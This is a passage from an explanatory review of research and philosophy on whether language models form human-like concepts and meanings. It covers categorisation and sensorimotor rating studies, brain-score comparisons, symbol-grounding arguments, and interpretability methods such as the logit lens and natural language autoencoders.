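The score is based on the information bottleneck, a theory that originally measured meaning by how much a category reveals about some other variable of interest. Shani and colleagues had no such variable, so they used distance instead. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the original theory to colour names and treated human naming as efficient compression. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, conclude that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle of efficient compression, although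 some leading models ended up with categories that were too simple.

### Objects from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, got a much closer match from activations by changing the input. A single word like "bat" is ambiguous, so they gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a description instead, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". They put other descriptions before it, each followed by the right word, and used the activation from which the model would predict "moon". With 24 examples in the prompt, the model named 89 per cent of the objects correctly.

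When they assigned each object to the category with the nearest prototype, 90.6 per cent ended up in the right one, compared with 77.9 per cent for FastText, a later relative of word2vec. This is an easier test than the one Shani and colleagues set, because the program is given the categories and doesn't have to discover them.

The activations also predicted people's ratings of objects on particular scales, such as the speed of animals or the age of clothing. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation was 0.82, while the ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.95. The correlation was lowest for the age of clothing. Typicality isn't one of these scales, but the result strongly suggests that models represent at least some of the gradations within categories.

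Odd-one-out choices were harder to predict:

| Method | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| FastText | 43.5% |
| Llama 3 activations | 52.4% |
| Limit set by people's own consistency | 67.7% |

Llama covered 56 per cent of the gap between guessing and the limit, and FastText covered 30 per cent. Llama's activations did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. But the people had seen pictures, while the model had only descriptions, so its input may have lacked some of the information that guided their choices.

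Du and colleagues (2024) used prompting instead in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, they collected odd-one-out choices from GPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. They built vectors with 66 entries from each model's choices, as others had done with people's choices. Many entries had obvious interpretations, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the vectors strongly resembled the human ones. Xinhua (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text made choices more like people's.

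Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, didn't find this advantage in a much larger comparison. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, using a set of 128 objects. They turned the answers into vectors, then rotated and rescaled these to fit the human vectors as well as possible. Training on images made no difference by itself, and predicted a slightly worse match once they controlled for other differences between the models. Few of the models were trained on images, so this part of the result is shaky.

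Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a human-like structure. It may change the model's concepts or just make the model better at answering the question, and it's impossible to tell which from prompting alone. More capable models didn't always match people better. Several open models scored lower than GPT-5.4 on a reasoning benchmark but matched people more closely, and FastText did surprisingly well.

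A language model's answers to one kind of question may also fail to match its answers to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared lists of features with similarity choices for the same 30 items. The two tasks gave a consistent structure for people but not for the language models of the time.

### Senses and movement

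The errors over colour and texture suggest that models may be weakest on what people learn through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on the same scales people had used. The researchers asked the models how much human beings experience something by touch, because a model asked about its own experience would reply that it has no body.

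They compared each model with individual people, and counted the scales on which they found no evidence that a model agrees with a person less than two people agree with each other:

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (pleasantness, concreteness…) | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The comparison with pairs of people matters because people themselves agree less about movement than about the senses. In Trott and Bergen's study, a typical rater's scores correlated with the average of the others' at 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for movement.

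Xu, Peng and colleagues also combined several ratings of each word into a vector and compared how models and people arrange the words. The match was again best on the scales that involve no particular sense or movement. The two OpenAI models matched people least well on movement, while the two Google models did about equally poorly on the senses and movement. Writers may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or movement may be harder to learn about without a body, and the ratings fit either explanation.

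GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Their improvement over these text-only models was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, such as how easily people can picture something. How closely a scale is related to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26 per cent in Gemini's. This suggests that the images helped, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways. In a further test by the same researchers, DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4, which counts against the view that images made the difference.

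Language models can easily learn some sensory knowledge, such as knowledge of colour, from text. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on this study (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), cites work in which language models reproduced people's associations between colours and adjectives. This agrees with Huh and colleagues' comparison of colour words with photographs. It is also compatible with Llama's mistakes on odd-one-out choices, because a model can learn from text that crimson is close to scarlet without learning when people will group three pictures by colour.

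The gap in ratings is also fairly easy to reduce. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human sensory and movement ratings and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's and people's arrangements of the words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

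The training provided only numbers and no sensory experience, so missing knowledge about the words can't explain all of the earlier low scores. Some may have come from the model not knowing how people use the scales. But the improvement depended on the form of the task. When the researchers instead trained the model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings of individual words were hardly closer to people's than before.

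### What comes to mind for "justice"

Asking a model for a rating tells it which property to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) examined which properties models produce when none is specified. They asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated this ten times. They then sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and word associations. For each type, they correlated its frequency in a model's answers with its frequency in people's answers across the nouns.

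No model had an average correlation above 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different set of types, the best models reached 0.33 and people 0.91. Compared with people, the models gave far more word associations and far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the weakness isn't limited to old models.

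The human figure is for whole groups of people, and a single person's lists would agree less well with the average. But random variation in the lists can't explain the models' low scores, because the models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people. The sorting of the answers doesn't explain them either. A Gemini model sorted them, and when people re-sorted the answers of three models, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

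The same 21 models did much better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with a human limit of about 0.89. Larger models matched people more closely.

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined activations in two small Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders. On most scales, including sensory scales on which the models' own ratings were poor, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Choosing the best of many features somewhat inflates these correlations, but steering with the chosen features also worked. Strengthening the feature for social matters raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points. The models evidently have some of this information but don't use it the way people do when they list properties.

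Chlapanis and colleagues blame next-word prediction training, which encourages a model to rely on words that occur together. Another possibility is that chatbots learn a style of answering. A participant in a psychology experiment who reads "grief" may describe how grief feels, while a chatbot may give something closer to a dictionary entry. Comparing models' performance on this task before and after instruction tuning would help separate the two explanations.

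### Predicting brain activity

Brain scans can measure human concepts without depending on what people say or choose. Functional MRI tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of activity in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. In most studies, people and a model receive the same stimuli, and researchers train a linear probe to predict each voxel's activity from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is called the brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, 22 of which used this method.

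Activations that Xu, Zhang and colleagues took from Llama 3 predicted activity in much of the visual cortex while people looked at pictures of objects, although the model had read only descriptions of them. The predictions were especially good in regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Vectors built from people's odd-one-out choices predicted activity better in the early visual areas, which fits the model's trouble with colour and texture. Vectors that Du and colleagues built from models' answers also matched activity in regions that respond to faces and places.

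Like other results from probes, a brain score shows that the activations contain information related to brain activity, but not that the brain organises this information in the same way. Longer vectors can also raise the score because they give the program more numbers to work with. One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, therefore used untrained models of the same size as a baseline, and the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Llama's much longer vectors may likewise explain part of its advantage over FastText on the brain data.

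Training still seems to matter. In their review, López-Cardona and colleagues cite a study in which some of the match between models and the brain's language regions remained after researchers accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. In another study, a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, came close to the best scores, and billions more words added little. They conclude that brains and models may share abstract structure, as the Platonic hypothesis would suggest. That conclusion seems a little too strong, given how much the results depend on the baseline.

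### Similar results by different means

Even a perfect match in ratings or choices wouldn't show that people and models arrive at them in the same way. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) makes this argument using tests of language use rather than concepts. When people rate how acceptable a sentence is, reading a passage beforehand pulls their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Seeing a picture beforehand has almost no such effect on people, but it does affect models that handle images. Lappin thinks that people filter out the picture, while a model keeps it as part of the context for everything that follows.

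Memory may also explain why models can be better than people at matching a verb to a distant subject, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Lappin further argues that models rely more on pattern recognition than general reasoning, but most of the evidence comes from older models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, so it is a weak guide to current ones.

In another experiment that Lappin describes, people and five models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. People scored 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence, and the best models 0.45. The human stories were much harder to predict. For Qwen3-VL, predicting the next token in a human story was about as uncertain as choosing among 14 equally likely options, compared with 3 or 4 for stories by other models. Lappin connects this with the greater originality of human writing. It may also mean that models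 write like one another, just as they listed similar properties for abstract words.

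## Can numbers learned from text mean anything?

Even if a model matched people's ratings of "horse" on every scale psychologists have, we could still ask whether its vector for "horse" is about horses. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or vector to the thing in the world it is about. Seeing, hearing and riding horses presumably provides much of this connection for people, but a model trained on text has only received tokens.

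Researchers disagree about how much that matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Suppose somebody has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words to look up. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) thought this would be hard but perhaps possible for an adult who, like people who decipher dead languages, could draw on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language.

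The dictionary is a variation on John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself following a program that answers Chinese messages by the shapes of the characters alone. The answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. According to Harnad, the symbols in such a system, like the words in a book, have meaning only because a reader supplies it. Harnad called this meaning parasitic and asked how a system could have meaning of its own.

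Harnad's answer starts with the senses. People learn to pick out the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and "horse" is the name for whatever has those features. Once enough words are connected to the senses in this way, people can learn others from descriptions. A child who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from one sentence.

Harnad posed the problem for programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Neural networks didn't count as such programs, and Harnad proposed that they could learn the filters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore restates the problem for language models. Vectors aren't arbitrary in the way dictionary symbols are, because words with similar uses get similar vectors. But this similarity comes from text, and it isn't obvious how more text would connect the vector for "horse" to actual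 horses.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the case against language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place.

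The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it replies with something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because the task requires knowing which things the words stand for.

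The argument has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
- A model trained to predict text receives only form, such as marks on a page.
- Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The octopus in their thought experiment has a great many expressions but none of the intents.

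Searle assumes the program answers perfectly, so no performance could refute his argument. Bender and Koller make a testable prediction that the answers will go wrong. They give an example from 2019, when they told GPT-2 about a bear and some sticks and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Later results count against the prediction. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that Bender and Koller also expected arithmetic to be impossible to learn from form, and that researchers have since taught small transformers to add. Bender and Koller also proposed a test in which a model trained on Java programs has to work out what a program does when it runs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models match or exceed people on benchmarks that include programming. This result does not cleanly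 refute Bender and Koller, because they had allowed that public code contains tests that list inputs with their expected outputs. They counted these tests as partial grounding, but only for a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise them.

Guerzhoy argues that form contains more information than Bender and Koller assume. The octopus could consider many possible worlds above the sea and keep the simplest one that explains the messages. Astronomers worked out how the planets move in much the same way, using observations because they couldn't experiment on the planets. The octopus also feels the tides and notices when it gets dark, and could match these to patterns in the messages. Because that would be a kind of grounding, Guerzhoy also suggests that constants such as π could serve as clues to someone who shares no experiences with the speakers.

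### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning doesn't have to be a relation to something outside language. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing can exist, and they can reason about where a King of San Francisco would live. Even a word for an ordinary object is hard to explain by pointing at examples. Postage stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and anyone who knows the word would accept these as stamps even if they had never considered them before.

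According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes from its connections to other concepts. The concept of a stamp is connected to payment and delivery, because somebody pays for a stamp and puts it on a letter to get the letter delivered. Those connections stay the same even if stamps themselves change. The equation F = ma is a purer example, since it relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people can say very little about what force ultimately is, but their thoughts about it aren't meaningless.

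Text could teach a model such connections because people's concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a 1980 result that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of one changing quantity. Text may likewise preserve more about the thoughts behind it than one would guess. Whether a given model has learned these connections depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so examining its training data can't settle the question.

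Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some words but not others, so the octopus knows only part of what "coconut" means.

The main difficulty is that two words can have the same role but refer to different things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers consists of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets conclude from "It's water" that the liquid is wet, drinkable and able to put out fires. Yet "water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, so the word's role can't explain the difference. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as something additional to role, but their theory then leaves open how a model's words come to refer.

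Millière and Buckner list other problems. If meaning depends on the whole network, a change in any one belief could change the meaning of every word. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, had in mind roles that run from what a creature senses to what it does, and a language model doesn't sense or act in any straightforward way. It is also unclear whether learning which words go together amounts to learning which conclusions follow. A model that has learned "A is B" but can't produce "B is A" without help, as in the experiments on stored facts, is missing an inference that anyone who grasped the sentence would make, so its concept of A is incomplete by the theory's own standard.

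### Names with a history

If ants at a picnic happened to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything. But if your friend Luke texted you the same sentence, he would have said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. That would be true even if the sentence were the only thing Luke had ever read about Peano.

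Mandelkern and Linzen use this case to argue that reference requires very little. Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, but his word "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they are still mistaken when they call an elm a beech, which is possible only if their word "beech" already refers to beeches.

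A model trained on the same sentence as Luke might repeat it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model received more than form, because the words have a history that connects them to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history. The question is then whether the model belongs to the community, as Luke does, or resembles the ants. They think the model's ordinary way of talking counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim this is decisive.

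One objection is that Saul Kripke's original account requires a speaker to intend to use a name as others do, and models may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner summarise several replies. Steffen Koch argues that the intention is needed only to ensure that a speaker continues past usage, which a model's design already does. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. New names are harder to explain because they have no past usage to continue. For example, a model can draw a figure out of keyboard characters and give its parts names that nobody in the training data used for them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that models may have intentions if attributing intentions to them best explains what they do.

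If mechanical repetition passes on reference, then the "Peano" on a photocopy refers to Peano too. This seems true and may be an acceptable consequence of the argument, but Harnad said the same about books in 1990 and didn't think it gave a book any meaning of its own.

Bender and Koller's octopus example concerns whether a model can learn what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen address the slightly different question of whether the model's words refer at all. A model's words could refer to coconuts even if the model could not tell a coconut from a rope. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the historical account but objects that it leaves out everything between the training text and the output. The account explains why "Paris" refers to a city, but not how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas.

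### What feedback training might add

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the vectors themselves could be about things, beyond the fact that the words have a history. They distinguish five relations that people call grounding: to things in the world (referential), to perception and movement (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to stored knowledge (epistemic), and between partners in a conversation (communicative). They argue that only the referential kind is at the heart of the problem.

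Their solution requires an internal state to carry information about a thing through some causal chain and to have the function of doing so. A frog shows why carrying information isn't enough. Suppose a state in its brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee", and the frog can never make a mistake. But evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to carry information about flies, and it is in error when a bee sets it off.

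Text can provide the causal chain, because people write about the Space Needle partly because of what it is like. The function is harder to find, because next-word training preserves whatever helps to predict words, and so seems to give internal states the function of tracking words rather than the world. But after learning to predict text, most chatbots go through feedback training, in which people rank their answers, partly by accuracy. If an internal state helps the model place the Space Needle in Seattle, this training preserves it because the Space Needle is in Seattle. The state's function then has something to do with the world, even if the model has no camera or robot body.

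But this argument has a gap, because people reward answers they believe. If nearly everyone believes a false thing about bulls, feedback will favour the false answer, so the function it creates may be to track what raters find convincing. The bee itself corrects the frog, whereas a model is corrected through other people's opinions. The account of function therefore has the same problem as probes for truth, which is the ambiguity between "true" and "widely accepted". The argument is stronger when feedback comes from people who check the facts, or from programs that either run or crash.

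Coelho Mollo and Millière may not disagree with Bender and Koller, who limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings and accepted that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. Feedback on accuracy is arguably such data. If so, the octopus argument could be right about the models of 2020 but have little bearing on a current chatbot.

### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes to a claim about the world. A person in situation h consults sources and interprets them, which gives a set of supported statements, P_human(h). The same person can instead prompt a model and interpret what comes back, which gives P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

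P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that everything it tells the person is something an ideally informed reader could have drawn from reliable sources. Anything outside that set is a hallucination. The framework deals neatly with ambiguous prompts. If one person asks about Paris in France and another types the same words about Paris in Texas, only statements in both of their sets are safe for the model to give. "It is a city" would pass and a population figure would not.

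However, the mathematics doesn't establish the philosophical conclusion. Floridi and colleagues draw an arrow for direct experience from people to the world but none from models, so they assume that models lack direct access. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the whole diagram, because they also think that models are connected to the world through people, and they count that as a connection.

Most of what an educated person knows about Peano or black holes also came from text. But in *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad argues in a dialogue with GPT-4 that learning from words depends on learning from the senses. Someone can learn about black holes from a book because they already connect "star", "light" and "dark" to things they have seen. ChatGPT has only the text, without those connections. Harnad is astonished at how well it does anyway, and suggests that regularities in language itself,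 which appear only at enormous scale, partly make up for what is missing.

Harnad's test requires a robot that can do everything a person can do, in conversation and in the physical world, with its words connected to what it does. This standard is demanding but testable. The gaps in models' ratings of touch and movement fit the prediction, although training on numerical ratings, with no sensory experience, closed much of the gap. Harnad also requires understanding to feel like something, which he says cannot be tested, because nobody could tell whether the robot felt anything.

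### Any three things have the same structure

Another way to connect vectors to the world is by resemblance, though this kind of resemblance is very easy to find. For example, if the activations for towns form a map, perhaps they are about the places on the map.

Suppose a model's activations for three towns lie along a line in the same order as the towns lie from north to south. It's tempting to say that the line represents latitude. But it also matches three composers in order of birth, or three coins in order of value. The mathematician Max Newman made a stronger version of this point in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Take a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon. In mathematics, a relation can be any set of pairs, so this is one:

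{(spoon, Moon), (Moon, Napoleon), (spoon, Napoleon)}

It orders the three exactly as "lies north of" orders the towns. Any three things have some relation with the right structure. So if we learn that the line has the same structure as some part of the world, we learn only that this part contains at least three things.

The natural reply is to count only relations such as distance or age and exclude made-up lists. This helps, especially with many items, because a random order of three towns has a 1 in 6 chance of being correct, while a random order of 20 has about a 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ chance. The order might still run from south to north instead of north to south, but a few labelled examples can settle the direction. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a few such examples were enough to align a language model's structure with the real one.

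Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the maps that probes find in language models. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a subtler one. If the activations match the pattern of which words occur together, and that pattern matches the map of Europe, then the activations match the map as well. Adding more towns doesn't show whether the activations represent the map or the word pattern, because the two resemble each other throughout. Convergence between models doesn't show this either, because two models with the same arrangement of vectors, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, could both have learned it from the text.

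Williams therefore adds a condition that philosophers who defend this approach broadly share. The system has to use the resemblance, and its success at some task has to depend on how close the resemblance is. Rats have cells that are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how rats plan, the animal searches this network of cells for a short route through a maze before it moves. If the network resembled the maze less closely, the rat would get lost more often, which is a reason to say that the network is about the maze.

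It is harder to say what a language model's task is. If the task is to produce likely text, then a resemblance to text explains the model's success, and no resemblance to the world is needed. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models use resemblances to the world itself, but doesn't think a successful probe is enough to show this. Researchers could look for cases where the two explanations predict different results, such as two villages that are close together but hardly ever appear in the same text. A model that estimates the distance between them correctly, but gets it wrong once researchers distort its internal map, would be relying on something more like geography.

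### Reference, understanding and concepts

All of this assumes that models need a connection to things in the world, which Havlík (2023) disputes in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*. Critics such as Searle say that a computer has syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics. Havlík replies that even to follow a rule, a program must recognize each symbol and its place in a chain, which is already a minimal kind of meaning. He concludes that syntax and semantics are not cleanly separated, so grounding isn't needed to connect them, and that a model can have real understanding rather than a simulation of it.

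The first step seems too weak to support the rest, since a vending machine can tell one coin from another without understanding anything about money. Havlík has a stronger case against Searle's belief that computers could recognise faces only with great difficulty, since neural networks now do it easily. But this shows that Searle underestimated machines' ability to recognise things, while his argument was about understanding. Havlík also grants that nobody has an unambiguous criterion for telling understanding from behaviour that merely looks like it.

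A good deal of the disagreement comes from running separate questions together. Luke refers to Peano and understands next to nothing about him. A model might sort animals and tools as people do, and so have human-like concepts in one respect, even if its words referred to nothing. Set side by side, the positions overlap less than one would expect from the tone of the debate. A dash means that the argument leaves the question open:

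| | Reference | Understanding | Human-like concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Impossible to learn from form | No | A weak reflection at most |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Optional for many words | — | In part |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Quite possibly | — | — |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, with feedback training | — | — |
| Harnad | Only through people | No | — |

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming models understand anything, know what they mean or have a conception of truth. Someone could accept their whole argument and still agree with Harnad that ChatGPT doesn't understand a word.

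### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) address the question of understanding, which three of the five positions in the table leave open. They start from the idea, common among philosophers of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They describe three grades of understanding and look for a mechanism behind each.

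The lowest grade is conceptual understanding, which a model has when one internal feature stands for the same thing under many descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Only the Golden Gate itself produces the strongest response, which suggests that the feature doesn't just represent bridges or landmarks in general. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature helps cause what the model says. The answer is also a clear misapplication, and many philosophers hold that something is a concept only if it can be applied wrongly.

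The middle grade is understanding the state of the world. A model does this when it connects such features into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and updates them as a situation changes. The highest grade is principled understanding, in which a compact mechanism replaces many memorised cases. The best-known sign of it is grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right, usually while its internal complexity falls.

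The same model can have all three grades and also rely on crude shortcuts, so Beckmann and Queloz prefer to ask which mechanism handles a given task. This seems like progress, because it explains how a system can do advanced mathematics and still fail a riddle. Millière and Buckner mention that models could still fail altered versions of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Closer study showed that even the Othello model, a prominent example of an internal world model, uses many local and sometimes conflicting rules.

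But the grades measure understanding only if understanding consists of connections. Harnad would say that Beckmann and Queloz have found something like a very well organised dictionary, which defines symbols only by other symbols. The evidence for the lowest grade also relies on sparse autoencoders, which can divide up the same activations differently depending on how many features they are set to learn.

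### What experiments could settle

Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that ruling out meaning in models and asserting it are equally premature until researchers know how the models' internal states work. Millière and Buckner describe how research on these states could go beyond probing and steering to identify a mistake in what a model represents.

Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a probe reads the subject as plural from the model's activations. Researchers can then shift the activation to "singular" without changing anything else. If the model now writes "is", its original error probably came from a false internal record of the subject. The same procedure would work for geography. When a model puts a town in the wrong country, researchers could check whether its internal coordinates for the town are wrong too, and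 whether correcting them corrects the answer.

Experiments could also test part of the argument from feedback. Researchers could test a model on true but widely denied statements before and after feedback training, to see whether the states that influence its answers move closer to the truth or to popular opinion. If the states didn't move, the supposed link between feedback and the world would look doubtful. Bender and Koller's predictions about what a text-only learner can't do could also be tested experimentally, but someone would have to train a model on text without pictures, ratings or checked answers.

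No result of this kind would decide whether borrowed reference is real reference, or whether understanding has to feel like something. Nor would it settle the dispute over function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that appears by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. The equivalent for a language model would be a copy of a trained chatbot whose weights all came, by chance, from a random number generator. The copy would give the same answers as the original, and every probe and intervention would have the same result. The copy's vectors mean exactly what the original's do if meaning is conceptual role, but they mean nothing yet if meaning requires a history of selection. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view, they could acquire content once the copy began to learn from feedback. Since the two models are identical inside,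 no measurement could favour one answer over the other.

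## Can a model's activations be translated into words?

A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and a person still has to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder responds to. A method that turned an activation directly into a sentence would be far more convenient. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that come fairly close to this. One writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the other produces a ranked list of words. Both outputs are easy to read, so readers may be tempted to believe everything in them.

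### The logit lens

Both methods build on earlier attempts, the simplest of which is the logit lens. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. A model normally applies its unembedding, U, only to the state after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to an earlier state h, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

lens(h) = softmax(U h)

This makes some sense because every layer adds to the same running total, so the state halfway through the network is an unfinished version of the final one. Geva and colleagues read the values in feed-forward layers the same way, but this worked only in the upper layers. The logit lens has the same weakness.

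The logit lens can be wrong because a model can use different directions for the same thing at different depths. Suppose vectors have only two entries, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". If layer 10 represents a spider as (0, 1), and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the logit lens gives "eight" at layer 10. That answer looks sensible in a text about spiders, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

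### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A list of likely words also leaves out how the words are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, generate whole paragraphs instead by training two models together. A verbaliser describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information in the original.

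The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and at one position in the prompt the program replaces the token's embedding with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final matrix and a constant vector convert its state at the last token into an estimate of the activation.

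Both models train to reduce the same loss:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is a description that the verbaliser wrote for it, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from z. To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.8, and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

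In each training step, the verbaliser writes descriptions for a batch of activations. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights slightly to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement instead, because it chooses whole words, and a word can't be adjusted slightly. Suppose it writes three descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructions have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training makes the first description more probable and the third less probable. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it first wrote.

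The starting point for training matters a lot. A plain copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read the openings of many texts and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each text stopped. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the training steps adding roughly the same amount.

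In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The loss rewards only good reconstruction, which two networks can achieve with a code people can't read just as well as with English. The readable style comes from Opus 4.5's summaries, and some of the content may too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt is leading and introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

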